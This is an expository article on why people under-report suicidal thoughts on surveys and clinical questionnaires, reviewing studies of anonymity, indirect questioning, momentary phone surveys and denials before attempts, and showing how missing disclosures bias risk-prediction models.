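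If some people hide suicidal thoughts even on anonymous surveys, the true *c* is lower than the estimate. For example, if only 80% of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts admitted them on Warner's anonymous survey, *c* would be 0.20 instead of 0.26. Nobody knows the real percentage. *Detecting Potential Underreporting of Suicide Ideation Among U.S. Military Personnel* (2019) describes an attempt to estimate how many people hid suicidal thoughts, using a statistical model that predicted ideation from 497 people's hopelessness and their feelings of being a burden or not belonging. By its estimate, about 10% of those who reported no ideation would be expected to have it. That would be a large number of hidden positives, but people can feel hopeless and cut off without thinking about suicide, and there was no independent way to check who did.

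Surveys can record some of the reluctance to disclose suicidal thoughts by letting people decline to answer, as the Dutch survey that Mérelle and colleagues used did. However, some people who decline may simply find the question intrusive.

Taken one at a time, these corrections put *c* for Warner's routine form between 0.20 and 0.44, unless careless answers were more common than 2%. However, some of the missing answers may not have been deliberately concealed. Only about a fifth of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine form, while the gap between the two forms suggests that the routine form missed about two-thirds of such cases. Some soldiers may have rushed through the routine form without feeling uncomfortable. Many believed that a positive result would delay their return home, although this was never official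 policy. Patients in a civilian clinic face different consequences for a positive result, so 0.26 should not be applied to a hospital's data.

### Confidential surveys and null results

Evidence from civilians is more limited. In *Inconsistencies in Self-Reports of Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Across Assessment Methods*, Deming, Harris and colleagues (2021) asked 72 adults from the Boston area and, separately, 169 veterans about suicidal ideation and attempts. They asked by phone, in person, on a questionnaire and on a confidential exit survey, which participants sealed in an envelope. In both samples, reports were most common on the exit survey. Follow-up questions gave little evidence that participants had been deliberately inaccurate earlier. The exit survey came near the end of a three- or four-hour visit, so the earlier questions may also have brought back memories.

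Deming and colleagues also cite studies from 1973 and 1994 in which people disclosed more to a computer or on a questionnaire than to an interviewer. The low figure from the clinician's interview in Vannoy's study fits this pattern. A computer can make disclosure easier without making it anonymous, because the answer can still go into a named record.

A credible promise of confidentiality may work about as well as anonymity. Kessler and colleagues ran three large army surveys in which soldiers who had agreed to take part could still withhold their names. A civilian university team held the data and promised never to share identities with the army. Between 21% and 31% of respondents withheld their names or other identifying details. These soldiers reported mental disorders no more often than those who could be traced, which suggests that fear of being traced did not strongly affect the answers.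 In the new-soldier survey, 15.5% of those who withheld details reported a disorder in the past 30 days, compared with 17.6% of those who could be traced. In the other two surveys, the figures were 13.1% against 13.2%, and 13.1% against 14.3%.

The soldiers chose whether to be anonymous, which weakens this comparison. Those who withheld their names may have been healthier, or so distrustful that they also withheld information on the survey. The comparison also covers disorders such as depression and panic, not suicidal thoughts. Kessler and colleagues describe the experimental research on anonymity and honesty as mixed, even among studies of the same behaviour.

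A randomised trial among veterans found no clear benefit from greater privacy. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, posted questionnaires to 324 men who had applied for PTSD disability benefits. One version had a visible code on the front page, one was traceable only until staff took it out of a numbered envelope, and one was never traceable. Among the 196 men who replied, the share reporting sexual abuse was 15%, 33% and 14%, in order of increasing privacy. The share screening positive for depression fell from 51% to 48% to 35%, though the fall could be due to chance. The questionnaire had no questions about suicidal thoughts.

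Murdoch and colleagues suspect that the three versions attracted different people. A third of the men who returned the fully anonymous version had visited a veterans' mental health service in the past year, compared with 54% and 65% of those who returned the other two. So a more private survey can raise or lower the reported rate by changing who responds, without making anyone more honest. Men who had applied for disability benefits may also have had a reason to report symptoms under their own names, so their answers would be a poor guide to those of people who fear the consequences of disclosure.

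### Asking indirectly

Indirect questioning hides each person's answer even from the researcher who analyses the data. In a list experiment, a random half of the sample sees a few harmless statements, and the other half sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.00, about 10% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement. *Can you repeat the question?* also describes a double version, in which everyone gets two lists and the sensitive statement appears on one of them.

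Deal (2025), in *Covariate-dependent Reporting Bias*, ran a list experiment with 2,501 paid participants recruited through Prolific. The study's registration, *Characterizing Misreporters* (2025), gives the sensitive statement as "During the past year, I seriously considered attempting suicide." Deal found no sign that people under-reported suicidal ideation when asked directly, and slight signs that they over-reported it. In the same survey, the estimated share of people who were not heterosexual was 31% from the list experiment and 16% from direct questioning, so the method seems able to detect under-reporting.

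This null result is consistent with the military figures. Deal's respondents answered the direct question online, for a researcher who had no role in their care or career, so those with suicidal thoughts may have had little reason to hide them. If anything, the result suggests that *a* may be close to 1 in online surveys, which would make anonymous answers a better benchmark.

But list experiments are imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 1,250 people, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the share of soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts in Warner's survey. Narrowing it to one point would take about 77,000 people per group. *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina* reports a similarly imprecise list estimate of 2.4% for personal exposure, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.4% to 10.2%.

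Randomised response uses chance to protect each answer. For example, a respondent privately rolls a die, and the result decides whether to answer the sensitive question or just say "yes". A newer variant, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born between January and March. People say only whether their two answers are the same or different. If a share *p* would say "yes" to the harmless question, the share who say "same" is

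λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*),

so π = (λ + *p* − 1)/(2*p* − 1). With *p* = 0.25 and 72.5% saying "same", π is 5%.

People who don't follow the instructions can produce that 5% even if nobody in the sample has suicidal thoughts. If 10% of the sample picked "same" or "different" at random, 72.5% of the whole sample would say "same". This matters because, according to *More is not always better*, most studies of indirect questioning only compare the results with direct answers, which makes it easy to mistake a higher figure for a more accurate one. *Controlling social desirability bias* cites a meta-analysis that found randomised response more valid than direct questions, but it also cites studies in which randomised response gave the same figure as direct questions, a lower one or even a negative one.

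### What anonymity costs

The most serious drawback of anonymous answers is that nobody can trace and help the people who report suicidal thoughts. Warner's team learned that about 80 soldiers in the brigade had suicidal thoughts but could not tell which ones. *Personality Factors and Suicide Risk in a Representative Sample* acknowledges the same problem in a German survey, where interviewers did not read the anonymous questionnaires and so may have missed people who needed support.

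Anonymity also prevents researchers from following people over time. Fear and colleagues note that an anonymous survey can show whether a problem is becoming more common in an army, but not what happens to the individuals who report it. An anonymous "yes" can't serve as a label for a prediction model because researchers can't match it to a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions. They can still use anonymous answers to estimate *c*, and use that estimate to correct a model's measured accuracy.

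Estimating *c*(*x*), the disclosure rate for people with particular characteristics, is harder. If both forms ask for age and sex, researchers can calculate the ratio separately for young men or older women. But each extra question makes respondents easier to identify and each subgroup smaller. Warner's survey had only about 80 positives to divide among subgroups.

List experiments offer a partial way round this, because they can show what hidden positives are like as a group without revealing who they are. Deal demonstrates the method on older data about same-sex sexual experience. Asked directly, 17.2% reported such experience, and 23.4% of them were Christian. The list put the true share at 28.8%, of whom 33.8% were Christian. People who reported it directly therefore make up 59.7% of the full group and people who hid it 40.3%. If *h* is the share of Christians among those who hid it,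 then

0.338 = 0.597 × 0.234 + 0.403 × *h*,

which makes *h* about 49%. Deal proposes using such averages to correct the weights in a prediction model, but they are even less precise than the overall estimate, and the method requires that the sensitive statement not change how people answer the others.

Other designs keep part of the link between survey answers and administrative records. Murdoch and colleagues put a sticker on each questionnaire with a code for facts such as age group, branch of service and recent use of veterans' health care. Thousands of people could share a code, so the researchers could connect some administrative data to each set of answers without identifying the respondent. The code can't be too specific, and it can't include anything that happens after the survey is sent out.

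*The Airman's Edge Project*, which describes a military suicide prevention study, explains another option, which is to link each person's anonymous surveys with a code. Participants build the code from answers to personal questions and enter it on every survey. Researchers have matched up to 92.7% of responses this way. However, the codes don't link surveys to medical records, and nobody can use them to contact a participant who reports suicidal thoughts.

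## The same person asked more than once

When researchers ask identified people about suicidal thoughts several times, they can see whose answers conflict, which an anonymous survey can't show. They can also check when an answer changed and who was asking. But repeated questioning misses people who have suicidal thoughts but deny them every time. Two conflicting answers may also both be true, because the thoughts may have started or stopped in between.

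### A month of phone surveys

Momentary surveys, also called ecological momentary assessment, are brief questions sent to a person's phone several times a day. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent them three times a day for 30 days to adults who had thought about killing themselves in the past six months, and afterwards asked 94 of the participants how honest they had been. When someone reported moderate or strong thoughts of killing themselves, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours to assess the danger and, if necessary, make a safety plan. The team completed 78 of these check-ins with 33 people, and none led to a police visit or a hospital stay.

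All but two of the 94 had reported some suicidal thoughts on their phones, though only 81 remembered having any during a survey. Of those, 48 (59.3%) said they had denied or understated their thoughts at least once, and 26 said they had done so repeatedly. Understating was slightly more common (37 of 81) than complete denial (31 of the 79 who answered that question).

The 59.3% is the share of participants who understated their suicidal thoughts on at least one survey. Each participant completed about 72 surveys, so the share of false answers was probably much lower. However, as in other surveys about concealment, the figure leaves out the most guarded people.

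Of the 49 people who had considered denying their thoughts, 39 (80%) said they didn't want the researchers to contact them. Twenty-seven (55%) feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and 16 (33%) feared involuntary hospitalisation. The reasons for considering understatement were similar. Six people added feelings such as guilt, embarrassment or a sense of being a burden. The survey probably undercounts these feelings because they weren't on its list of reasons. Blanchard's therapy clients ticked shame on a list far more often than they volunteered it.

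Half of these people feared an emergency visit even though the researchers had explained, from a script, that survey answers alone could not cause one. The explanation may still have helped, but the study had no comparison group that went without it.

Three months later, 43 participants gave usable suggestions for making honest answers easier. Twenty-three said they would be fully comfortable only without certain safety measures, such as compulsory check-ins or the possibility of an emergency visit. Six wanted more detail about the procedure, four wanted a shorter check-in and three wanted the option of a text message. But seven said that knowing help was available encouraged honesty, and three were more comfortable because they knew the team would check in. Knorr and Ammerman recommend that researchers contact people only when there are signs of imminent danger, offer a choice between calls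 and texts, and ask at the start what might stop someone from answering honestly. Under the first recommendation, people with moderate suicidal thoughts would no longer get a call that some of them found helpful.

Participants who had denied or understated their thoughts were younger than the rest (31 versus 38 on average), more often employed, and had had fewer lifetime episodes of suicidal thinking. The two groups did not differ in past suicide attempts. These three differences came from about fifteen comparisons in a small sample, so some may be due to chance.

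### When an answer sets off a phone call

Suppose a man reports strong suicidal thoughts on Monday evening, a researcher phones him, and he reports almost none on Tuesday. The call may have helped him. He may still have the thoughts but hide them to avoid another call. Or Monday may have been a bad evening, and the thoughts would have eased without the call. His ratings would be the same in all three cases.

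Bentley, Millner and colleagues (2023), in *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts*, looked for such effects in 434 adolescents and adults who had come to hospital with suicidal thoughts. Participants rated their intention to kill themselves up to six times a day for three months. A high rating triggered a safety message, which mentioned that the team might phone, and then a call. Participants lowered 22% of their high ratings after seeing the message. Adolescents lowered 43% of theirs and adults 10%, possibly because staff phoned an adolescent's parents first. Bentley and colleagues presume that most of these participants wanted to avoid the call, but they didn't ask, and suicidal intent can also fall within minutes.

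The evidence from the following surveys is weaker. After a high rating, the next one was 0.44 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the pattern among slightly lower ratings predicted. The call may have caused this difference, but the rating before a high one was also 0.47 points lower than predicted, and a call can't change an earlier answer. A very high rating usually marks an unusually bad moment, so the ratings on either side tend to be lower with or without a call, an effect known as regression to the mean. Participants were no less likely to complete surveys after a call.

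Knorr and Ammerman also found only a small difference. After an unusually high score for suicidal thoughts, the next score, on a scale from 4 to 20, averaged 4.95 if the person had completed a check-in and 5.22 if not. Some of the difference may be a real benefit, since 20 of 30 participants said the check-ins had reduced their suicidal thinking at least slightly. But 11 of the 17 people who had completed two or more check-ins said they had understated their thoughts at some point, the highest rate of any group.

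The questions can also affect the people who answer them. For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had answered momentary surveys after leaving a psychiatric hospital. Some said a survey had occasionally set off or intensified suicidal thoughts, but none said a survey had led to a suicidal act.

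### A clinician and a research assistant

Who asks may matter as much as what happens afterwards. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?*, Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues compared what 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York told their clinician with what they told a research assistant up to two weeks later. The study measured suicidal intent, which is narrower than ideation because it requires some intention of acting on the thoughts.

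| | Told the clinician | Did not tell the clinician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the research assistant | 16 | 81 | 97 |
| Did not tell the research assistant | 44 | 639 | 683 |
| Total | 60 | 720 | 780 |

More patients told only the research assistant (10.4%) than only the clinician (5.6%). This fits the military findings that people report more when the answer is less connected to their care. But concealment from clinicians doesn't easily explain the 44 patients who told only the clinician. Only 16 patients told both, and about 7 would have done so by chance if the two answers had been unrelated (97 × 60 ÷ 780). Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, is about 0.12.

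Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues argue that concealment probably explains much of the discrepancy, because intent changes less over time than ideation. But some patients may have got worse between seeing the clinician and seeing the research assistant. Patients who reported intent only to the research assistant were more depressed on questionnaires from the research visit than those who reported it only to the clinician. The measures also differed, since the research assistant recorded an answer to a set question, while the clinician judged whether the patient had indicated an intent to end their life at some point. Some patients may also have found it easier to talk the second time, which was always with the research assistant.

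### An attempt reported and later denied

In the Chicago hospital study by Ros and colleagues, 1,460 young people reported a lifetime suicide attempt during more than 23,000 screenings. Staff later screened 339 of them again, at about 500 visits, and in 140 of these repeat screenings (about 28%) the patient denied ever having attempted suicide. Real change can't explain these denials, because the question covers the patient's whole life. In 26 cases, the first answer was probably a mistake. In the other 114, staff assessed the patient's suicide risk despite the denial in 40 cases and did not in 74.

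Of those 74 denials, 69 (93%) came at visits for a medical complaint, compared with 46 (62%) of the same patients' original reports of an attempt. A young person who comes in with a physical illness may not want a psychiatric assessment as well. The way the cases were sorted exaggerates the difference, because staff were more likely to assess patients who had come for psychiatric or social reasons, and the patients they assessed went into the group of 40. The difference remains but is smaller when the two groups are combined, with 78 of 114 denials (68%) coming at medical visits, compared with 55 of the 114 original reports (48%).

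In 35 of the 74 cases, nobody had assessed the patient after the first disclosure. Ros and colleagues suggest that being ignored may have made these patients less willing to disclose again. Reports of recent suicidal thoughts also fell, from 38 of the 74 first visits to 5 of the later ones. Some patients had completed intensive treatment in between, so part of that fall may reflect real improvement.

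### Concealment, forgetting, reinterpretation or real change

Palmetto (2011), in *How UNreliable are adult-reported suicide attempts?*, lists four reasons why someone might report a suicidal event once and not again: they forget it, they come to see it differently, they knowingly deny it, or they didn't understand the question. In a large survey that asked adults about lifetime attempts twice, three years apart, the agreement between their answers had a kappa of 0.51. People were over 20 times as likely to withdraw an earlier report as to add a new one. Those who withdrew a report tended to mention the attempt when they were depressed and leave it out when they were not, which suggests that mood affects how people remember or interpret an attempt.

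Because suicidal thoughts come and go, researchers can rule out real change by asking about the same period twice. In *Detecting suicidal thoughts*, Gratch, Choo and colleagues surveyed 51 depressed adults by phone six times a day for a week and then interviewed them about that week. Of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on the phone, 58% told the interviewer they had had none. They were no less likely than the others to have a history of suicidal behaviour, so their denials can't be taken as a sign of low risk.

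That comparison changed two things at once, because participants had to remember a whole week and also tell a person. Shin and colleagues' study of adolescents separated the two by ending with both a survey and an interview. If reluctance to tell a person had been the main cause, the interview should have produced more denials than the survey, but it produced slightly fewer. Of the 73 adolescents who completed both, 65 gave consistent answers. This suggests that those who denied suicidal thoughts had forgotten them or judged them too faint to count. It doesn't rule out concealment, because both answers went to the same research team, and an adolescent who wanted to hide suicidal thoughts from that team would have denied them both times.

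To isolate concealment, a study would have to change only the consequences of the answer. Each person would answer the same question about the same period twice on the same day, in random order, once where the answer could lead to a call or a referral and once where it couldn't. Researchers would link the two answers and ask the person about any difference. The National Guard study came close to this design, but it used two different measures in a fixed order.

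Safety procedures need a different kind of trial, and Bentley and colleagues recommend studies that randomise the response to a worrying answer, for example between a call and an automated message. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, so it could not explain a difference between them. Randomising would not show whether people gave lower ratings after a call because they felt better or because they were hiding their thoughts, so the trial would also need a confidential survey whose answers trigger no safety procedure. Researchers can't ethically leave someone in immediate danger without help, so at the highest levels of risk they could compare only different kinds of contact.

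### Labels collected several times a day

Momentary surveys produce thousands of labels, and some research teams train models on them. False answers seem to cluster in particular people, so a large number of labels helps less in estimating how common false answers are than it would if they were scattered at random. In the hospital study, the correlation within a person for lowering a high rating was 0.89, where 0 would mean that high ratings from the same person were no more alike in this respect than high ratings from different people. That figure is imprecise because it is based on only 242 high ratings from 84 people.

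If *n* people give *m* answers each, and errors by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the answers contain about as much information about the average error rate as

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 80 people, 72 answers each and ρ = 0.5, the 5,760 labels are worth about 158. Sending more surveys to the same people would hardly help, whereas recruiting more people would.

Errors are probably also most common when risk is high, because high-risk answers prompt a call from the study team. Among the 53 participants in Knorr and Ammerman's study whom the team had contacted because of their answers, 29 (55%) said they had understated their thoughts at some point, compared with about 29% of the rest. People with more frequent or stronger thoughts also have more opportunities to understate them, so the calls may not explain the whole difference.

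The harm from understatement depends on how the label is defined. If a researcher codes any suicidal thoughts as 1, someone who reports severe thoughts as mild still gets the right label. If only severe thoughts count as 1, that person becomes a hidden positive. If the same person denies having any suicidal thoughts, the label is a false 0 under either rule.

Labels can also be missing when they matter most. In the hospital study, participants completed only 29% of the surveys on average. Spangenberg and colleagues told their participants that nobody would monitor the answers, so participants had no need to skip a survey to avoid a call. Even so, some doubted that such surveys could work in an acute crisis, when they would be less able and less willing to respond. If someone misses a survey during a crisis and a researcher fills it in with that person's last calm answer, the crisis is recorded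 as a 0.

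## What people had told clinicians before an attempt or a death

Researchers can also start with people who attempted suicide or died by it and look up what they had last told a clinician. Such studies are the source of the common claim that most people who die by suicide denied having suicidal thoughts. A denial can be true when someone gives it and out of date a day later, so the claim doesn't show that most of these people were hiding their thoughts, though it is often taken to mean that.

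### The last recorded answer

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Suicidal ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% as a test for later suicide, so about 59% of the people who died had no suicidal ideation on record when assessed. Of the people who expressed suicidal ideation, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of 9.1 years.

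Cambridge University Press's *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide* said the paper showed that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts when doctors ask in the preceding weeks and months. The paper says only that they had "not expressed" suicidal ideation at an earlier time, which could be years before they died. Some may never have been asked. In 52 of the 71 studies, clinicians judged whether ideation was present without a structured method, and McHugh and colleagues say that most of the studies did not make clear how ideation was determined.

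*How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) looked at denials closer to the event. Across 22 papers, about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal ideation in the previous week or month, as had about 30% of those who attempted suicide. *Predicting suicide attempts among soldiers who deny suicidal ideation* (Bernecker, Zuromski and colleagues) says that most people in both groups had denied ideation, which overstates Obegi's findings for attempts.

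Obegi also reports that about half of all people with suicidal ideation deny it in interviews. Some of these people may not have been hiding their thoughts. Obegi's review appears, from the account in Psychiatric News, to include the study by Gratch and colleagues, whose participants may have forgotten brief thoughts or judged them too faint to count.

The shortest gaps between denial and death are in Berman's *Risk Factors Proximate to Suicide and Suicide Risk Assessment* (2018), which covers 157 patients who died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied suicidal ideation when a clinician last asked, and half of them died within two days. The charts of patients who said "no" recorded much the same diagnoses, symptoms, behaviour and circumstances as the charts of those who said "yes". This similarity could mean that the patients who said "no" had the same thoughts and hid them, or that clinicians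 asked similar patients at different moments. Because everyone in the study died, it can't show how many patients with the same symptoms said "no" and lived.

### How a denial can be true

Suicidal thoughts can be very brief. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith and colleagues (2023) estimated that periods of severe suicidal desire last 9.5 hours on average with surveys at the usual intervals, but only 1.4 hours with much more frequent surveys. For 42 days, the team followed 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts, according to Harvard's *Tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023). If someone had one 1.4-hour period a day, a clinician who asked only about the present moment would have about a 6% chance of catching it (1.4 ÷ 24).

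Suicidal thoughts also fluctuate in adolescents. For *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) sent 51 adolescent psychiatric inpatients seven surveys a day for a week. Moment-to-moment changes within the same person accounted for 42% of the variation in suicidal ideation, and differences between people accounted for the rest. On a scale from 4 to 20, about 14% of ratings differed from the previous one by more than 4 points, though some participants' ratings never changed. Active ideation was slightly lower during the day, when most clinics are open, than in the evening.

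The last appointment may also have been weeks before the attempt. Harvard reports that half of the people who die by suicide saw a clinician in their final month. The psychologist Matthew Nock sees this as a weakness of relying on scheduled appointments, which can miss fleeting suicidal thoughts.

Because suicidal thoughts can change from hour to hour, "no" can easily be a true answer to a question about right now. But item 9 of the PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so someone who had suicidal thoughts last Tuesday and feels fine today should still answer "several days". "Not at all" is true only if the thoughts started after the person filled in the form. Otherwise the person forgot, discounted or hid them, or misread the question, like a patient in Richards and colleagues' study who answered only for that moment.

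Several patients interviewed by Richards and colleagues described attempts that followed little or no planning. Their accounts fit poorly with theories in which people pass through stages of rising risk, often beginning with a wish to be dead. *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, 2023) describes these theories.

The psychologists David Jobes and Thomas Joiner doubt that anyone attempts suicide without earlier suicidal thoughts. In their editorial *Reflections on Suicidal Ideation*, they argue that people who survive an attempt may deny earlier thoughts because they are embarrassed or confused, or because they expect a hostile reaction from staff. They also suggest that someone can return very quickly to ideas from an earlier suicidal period, so an attempt that looks sudden may have a long history. Even then, the person's last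 denial before the attempt could be true, because if the earlier period ended years ago, they may have had no suicidal thoughts when the clinician asked.

A "no" in a chart may not be the patient's own answer. Many record systems let clinicians insert standard phrases, so a note can include "denies suicidal ideation" even if nobody asked the patient. It is hard to say how often this happens, but studies that rely on charts would count each case as a denial.

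### Why so many attempts follow a "no"

Many attempts would follow a "no" even if everyone answered honestly, because far more people say "no" than "yes". Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death*, linked 1.2 million depression questionnaires from four US health systems to records of later attempts and deaths. The table shows how many questionnaires were followed by an attempt, fatal or not, within 30 days.

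| Answer to item 9 | Questionnaires | Followed by an attempt | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,023,903 | 447 | 0.04% |
| Any "yes" | 204,405 | 698 | 0.34% |
| Total | 1,228,308 | 1,145 | 0.09% |

The risk after a "yes" was nearly eight times the risk after a "no". Still, 39% of the attempts (447 of 1,145) followed a "no", because "no" answers were five times as common.

If a share *s* of people say "yes" and their risk is *R* times that of the others, the share of attempts that follow a "no" is

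(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *sR*).

Here *s* is 0.166 and *R* is 7.8, which gives 39%. If only 5% of people had said "yes" and *R* had stayed the same, 71% of attempts would have followed a "no". So the share of attempts that follow a "no" can be high where suicidal thoughts are rare and low where they are common, even if people are equally honest in both settings.

McHugh and colleagues found that suicidal ideation was about as strongly linked to suicide among psychiatric patients as among other people (odds ratios of 3.2 and 3.9). But 46% of the psychiatric patients who died by suicide had expressed suicidal ideation, compared with 22% of the others. The proportion of people in a study who had suicidal ideation explained 58% of the variation between studies in this percentage, the sensitivity.

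Treatment can also increase the share of attempts that follow a "no", because it can prevent attempts by people who answered "yes". Simon and colleagues note that most clinicians saw the answers and probably acted on them. Suppose that this care prevented half of the attempts that would otherwise have followed a "yes". Without it, 1,396 attempts would have followed a "yes" instead of 698, and only 24% of all attempts would have followed a "no".

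### What a "yes" adds

The risk of an attempt rose with each step up in the answer to item 9. Within 30 days, an attempt followed 0.04% of "not at all" answers, 0.22% of "several days", 0.43% of "more than half the days" and 0.76% of "nearly every day". After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, the risk for "nearly every day" was about 10 times the risk for "not at all" at 30 days, and still about 4 times after 18 months. Most of the difference remained when Simon and colleagues also adjusted for the severity of patients' other depressive symptoms.

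The link between reported suicidal thoughts and suicide is weaker among US veterans. Louzon, Bossarte and colleagues followed 391,492 Veterans Health Administration patients for up to two years in *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* (2016), and 310 died by suicide. The suicide rate rose from 44 per 100,000 person-years among patients who answered "not at all" to 176 among those who answered "nearly every day". After adjustment for other symptoms, diagnoses and the type of visit, the "nearly every day" group had 2.85 times the risk of the "not at all" group. Yet 222 of the 310 who died (71.6%) had answered "not at all" on their most recent questionnaire.

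Louzon and colleagues suggest that some of the 222 chose not to report suicidal thoughts. Such concealment would also help explain the weaker link, since people who hide suicidal thoughts raise the average risk of the group that says "no". But the veterans' study measured deaths rather than attempts, covered a longer period, and included only a third of patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. Any of these differences could weaken the link even if the veterans were no more likely to hide their thoughts.

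In the adolescent study *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 67.9% of those who attempted suicide within a year had reported no suicidal thoughts on item 9. This is much higher than Simon's 39% within a month, but a year leaves far more time for thoughts to begin after the questionnaire.

A "yes" is therefore a good reason to offer help, though very few people who give one will attempt suicide soon. Even among questionnaires with the answer "nearly every day", about 1 in 500 was followed by an attempt within a week. A "no" lowers the estimated risk but doesn't bring it to zero.

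### Separating concealment from change

If most of the denials were true and the suicidal thoughts started later, few of the attempts in the first days after the question should have followed a denial, and that share should then have grown. In Simon's data, 37% of the attempts in the first week followed a "not at all", compared with 40% of those in the rest of the month. Among the veterans, 61% of the deaths within 30 days (19 of 31) followed a denial, compared with 73% of the later ones (203 of 279), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

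So the passage of weeks explains little of the 37%. Concealment could explain it, but so could forgetting, or suicidal thoughts that began within days of the attempt. Some people who attempt suicide within a week of answering may also have been at low risk when they answered, because so many people answer "no" that even a tiny risk among them produces many attempts.

Psychiatric Times (2025) published a proposal to separately study patients who die within 24 hours of explicitly denying suicidal ideation. This would exclude denials made weeks before death and visits at which nobody asked. But a day is much longer than Coppersmith's 1.4 hours, so even these denials could have been true when patients made them.

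A better test would compare patients' answers on the clinic's form with their answers on a confidential survey the same day, and then follow the patients through their medical records. Someone who said "no" to the clinic, "yes" on the survey and later attempted suicide probably concealed their thoughts from the clinic. If someone answered "no" to both before an attempt, the thoughts may have begun later, or the person may have hidden them from everyone. Phone surveys over the following weeks could help show which.

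At the attempt rate in Simon's data, such a study would need about 230,000 "not at all" answers to observe 100 attempts within 30 days. Recruiting people at higher risk would reduce that number but also make it harder to justify leaving worrying answers unread.

### What the last answer implies about the disclosure rate

People reported thoughts of death or self-harm on 698 (61%) of the 1,145 questionnaires that preceded an attempt in Simon's data. The disclosure rate *c* in this group was between 61%, if the other 447 all came from people who had such thoughts and didn't report them, and 100%, if all 447 were answered truthfully. The data can't narrow this range. The same reasoning gives a range of 28% to 100% for the veterans who died and about a third to 100% for Berman's patients.

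Even the lower end of the range is uncertain. Simon and colleagues could count only attempts that appeared in medical, insurance or death records. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts may also hide an attempt, and would then be missing from the 447. Treatment biases the figure in the other direction by preventing attempts among people who said "yes".

These ranges apply only to people who went on to attempt suicide or die by it, and most people with suicidal thoughts never do. To estimate *c* for everyone with such thoughts, researchers would have to know how many of the people who said "no" were hidden positives. If that share is *h*, then

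risk after a "no" = *h* × *r*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *r*₀,

where *r*₁ is the risk for hidden positives and *r*₀ is the risk for people who truthfully said "no". Simon's data give only the left-hand side, 0.044%.

If hidden positives have the same risk as people who say "yes" (0.34%) and people who truthfully say "no" have none, *h* is 12.8%, or about 131,000 questionnaires, and *c* is 61%. If the truthful group instead has a risk of 0.02%, *h* falls to 7.4% and *c* rises to 73%. If the truthful group has no risk and hidden positives have half the risk of people who say "yes", *h* is 25.6% and *c* is 44%. All three sets of assumptions fit the same 447 attempts, so estimating *c* requires other data, such as a comparison of confidential and identified answers from the same patients.

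## How missing disclosures distort a trained model

A model trained on people's answers learns to predict who reports suicidal thoughts, so how much false denials distort it depends mostly on whether everyone who has such thoughts is about equally likely to report them.

### The label equation

Let *Y* be 1 if a person has suicidal thoughts and 0 if not. Let *S* be 1 if they answer "yes" and 0 if they answer "no", and let *x* be everything the model has on record about them, such as age and diagnoses. A "yes" can come from someone who has the thoughts and reports them, or from someone who doesn't have them and says "yes" anyway. So the chance of a "yes" from a person with record *x*, written P(*S*=1 | *x*), is the sum of two products. The first is the person's true risk of having suicidal thoughts, P(*Y*=1 | *x*), multiplied by the disclosure rate for people with that record, *c*(*x*). The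 second is the chance that the person has no such thoughts, P(*Y*=0 | *x*), multiplied by the chance that someone without them says "yes" anyway.

If nobody reports thoughts they don't have, the second product is zero. What remains is the true risk multiplied by the disclosure rate:

P(*S*=1 | *x*) = *c*(*x*) × P(*Y*=1 | *x*).

*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) derives a version of this equation in which the disclosure rate depends only on a person's group. The equation is also the starting point for positive-unlabelled learning, which treats labelled positives as reliable and everyone else as unknown. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of that field, gives false denials in questionnaires as an example of such data. If staff also lose some "yes" answers when they record or code them, the fraction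 they keep multiplies the right-hand side, just as the disclosure rate does.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records, 20 of them have suicidal thoughts, and 10 of those 20 say so. The training data then contain 10 ones and 90 zeros. A common training penalty, log loss, charges a predicted risk *q* for these patients

−10 log *q* − 90 log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* is 10%. The true figure of 20% appears nowhere in the data, so training on more patients would only bring the prediction closer to 10%.

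### When everyone is equally likely to disclose

In the simplest case, *c*, the probability that someone with suicidal thoughts discloses them, is the same for everybody. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random", because the people who disclose are a random sample of the people with suicidal thoughts. With enough data, the model's predictions are the true risks multiplied by *c*. If *c* is 0.5, someone with a true risk of 16% gets a prediction of 8%. The model still ranks people correctly, because multiplying every risk by the same number doesn't change their order.

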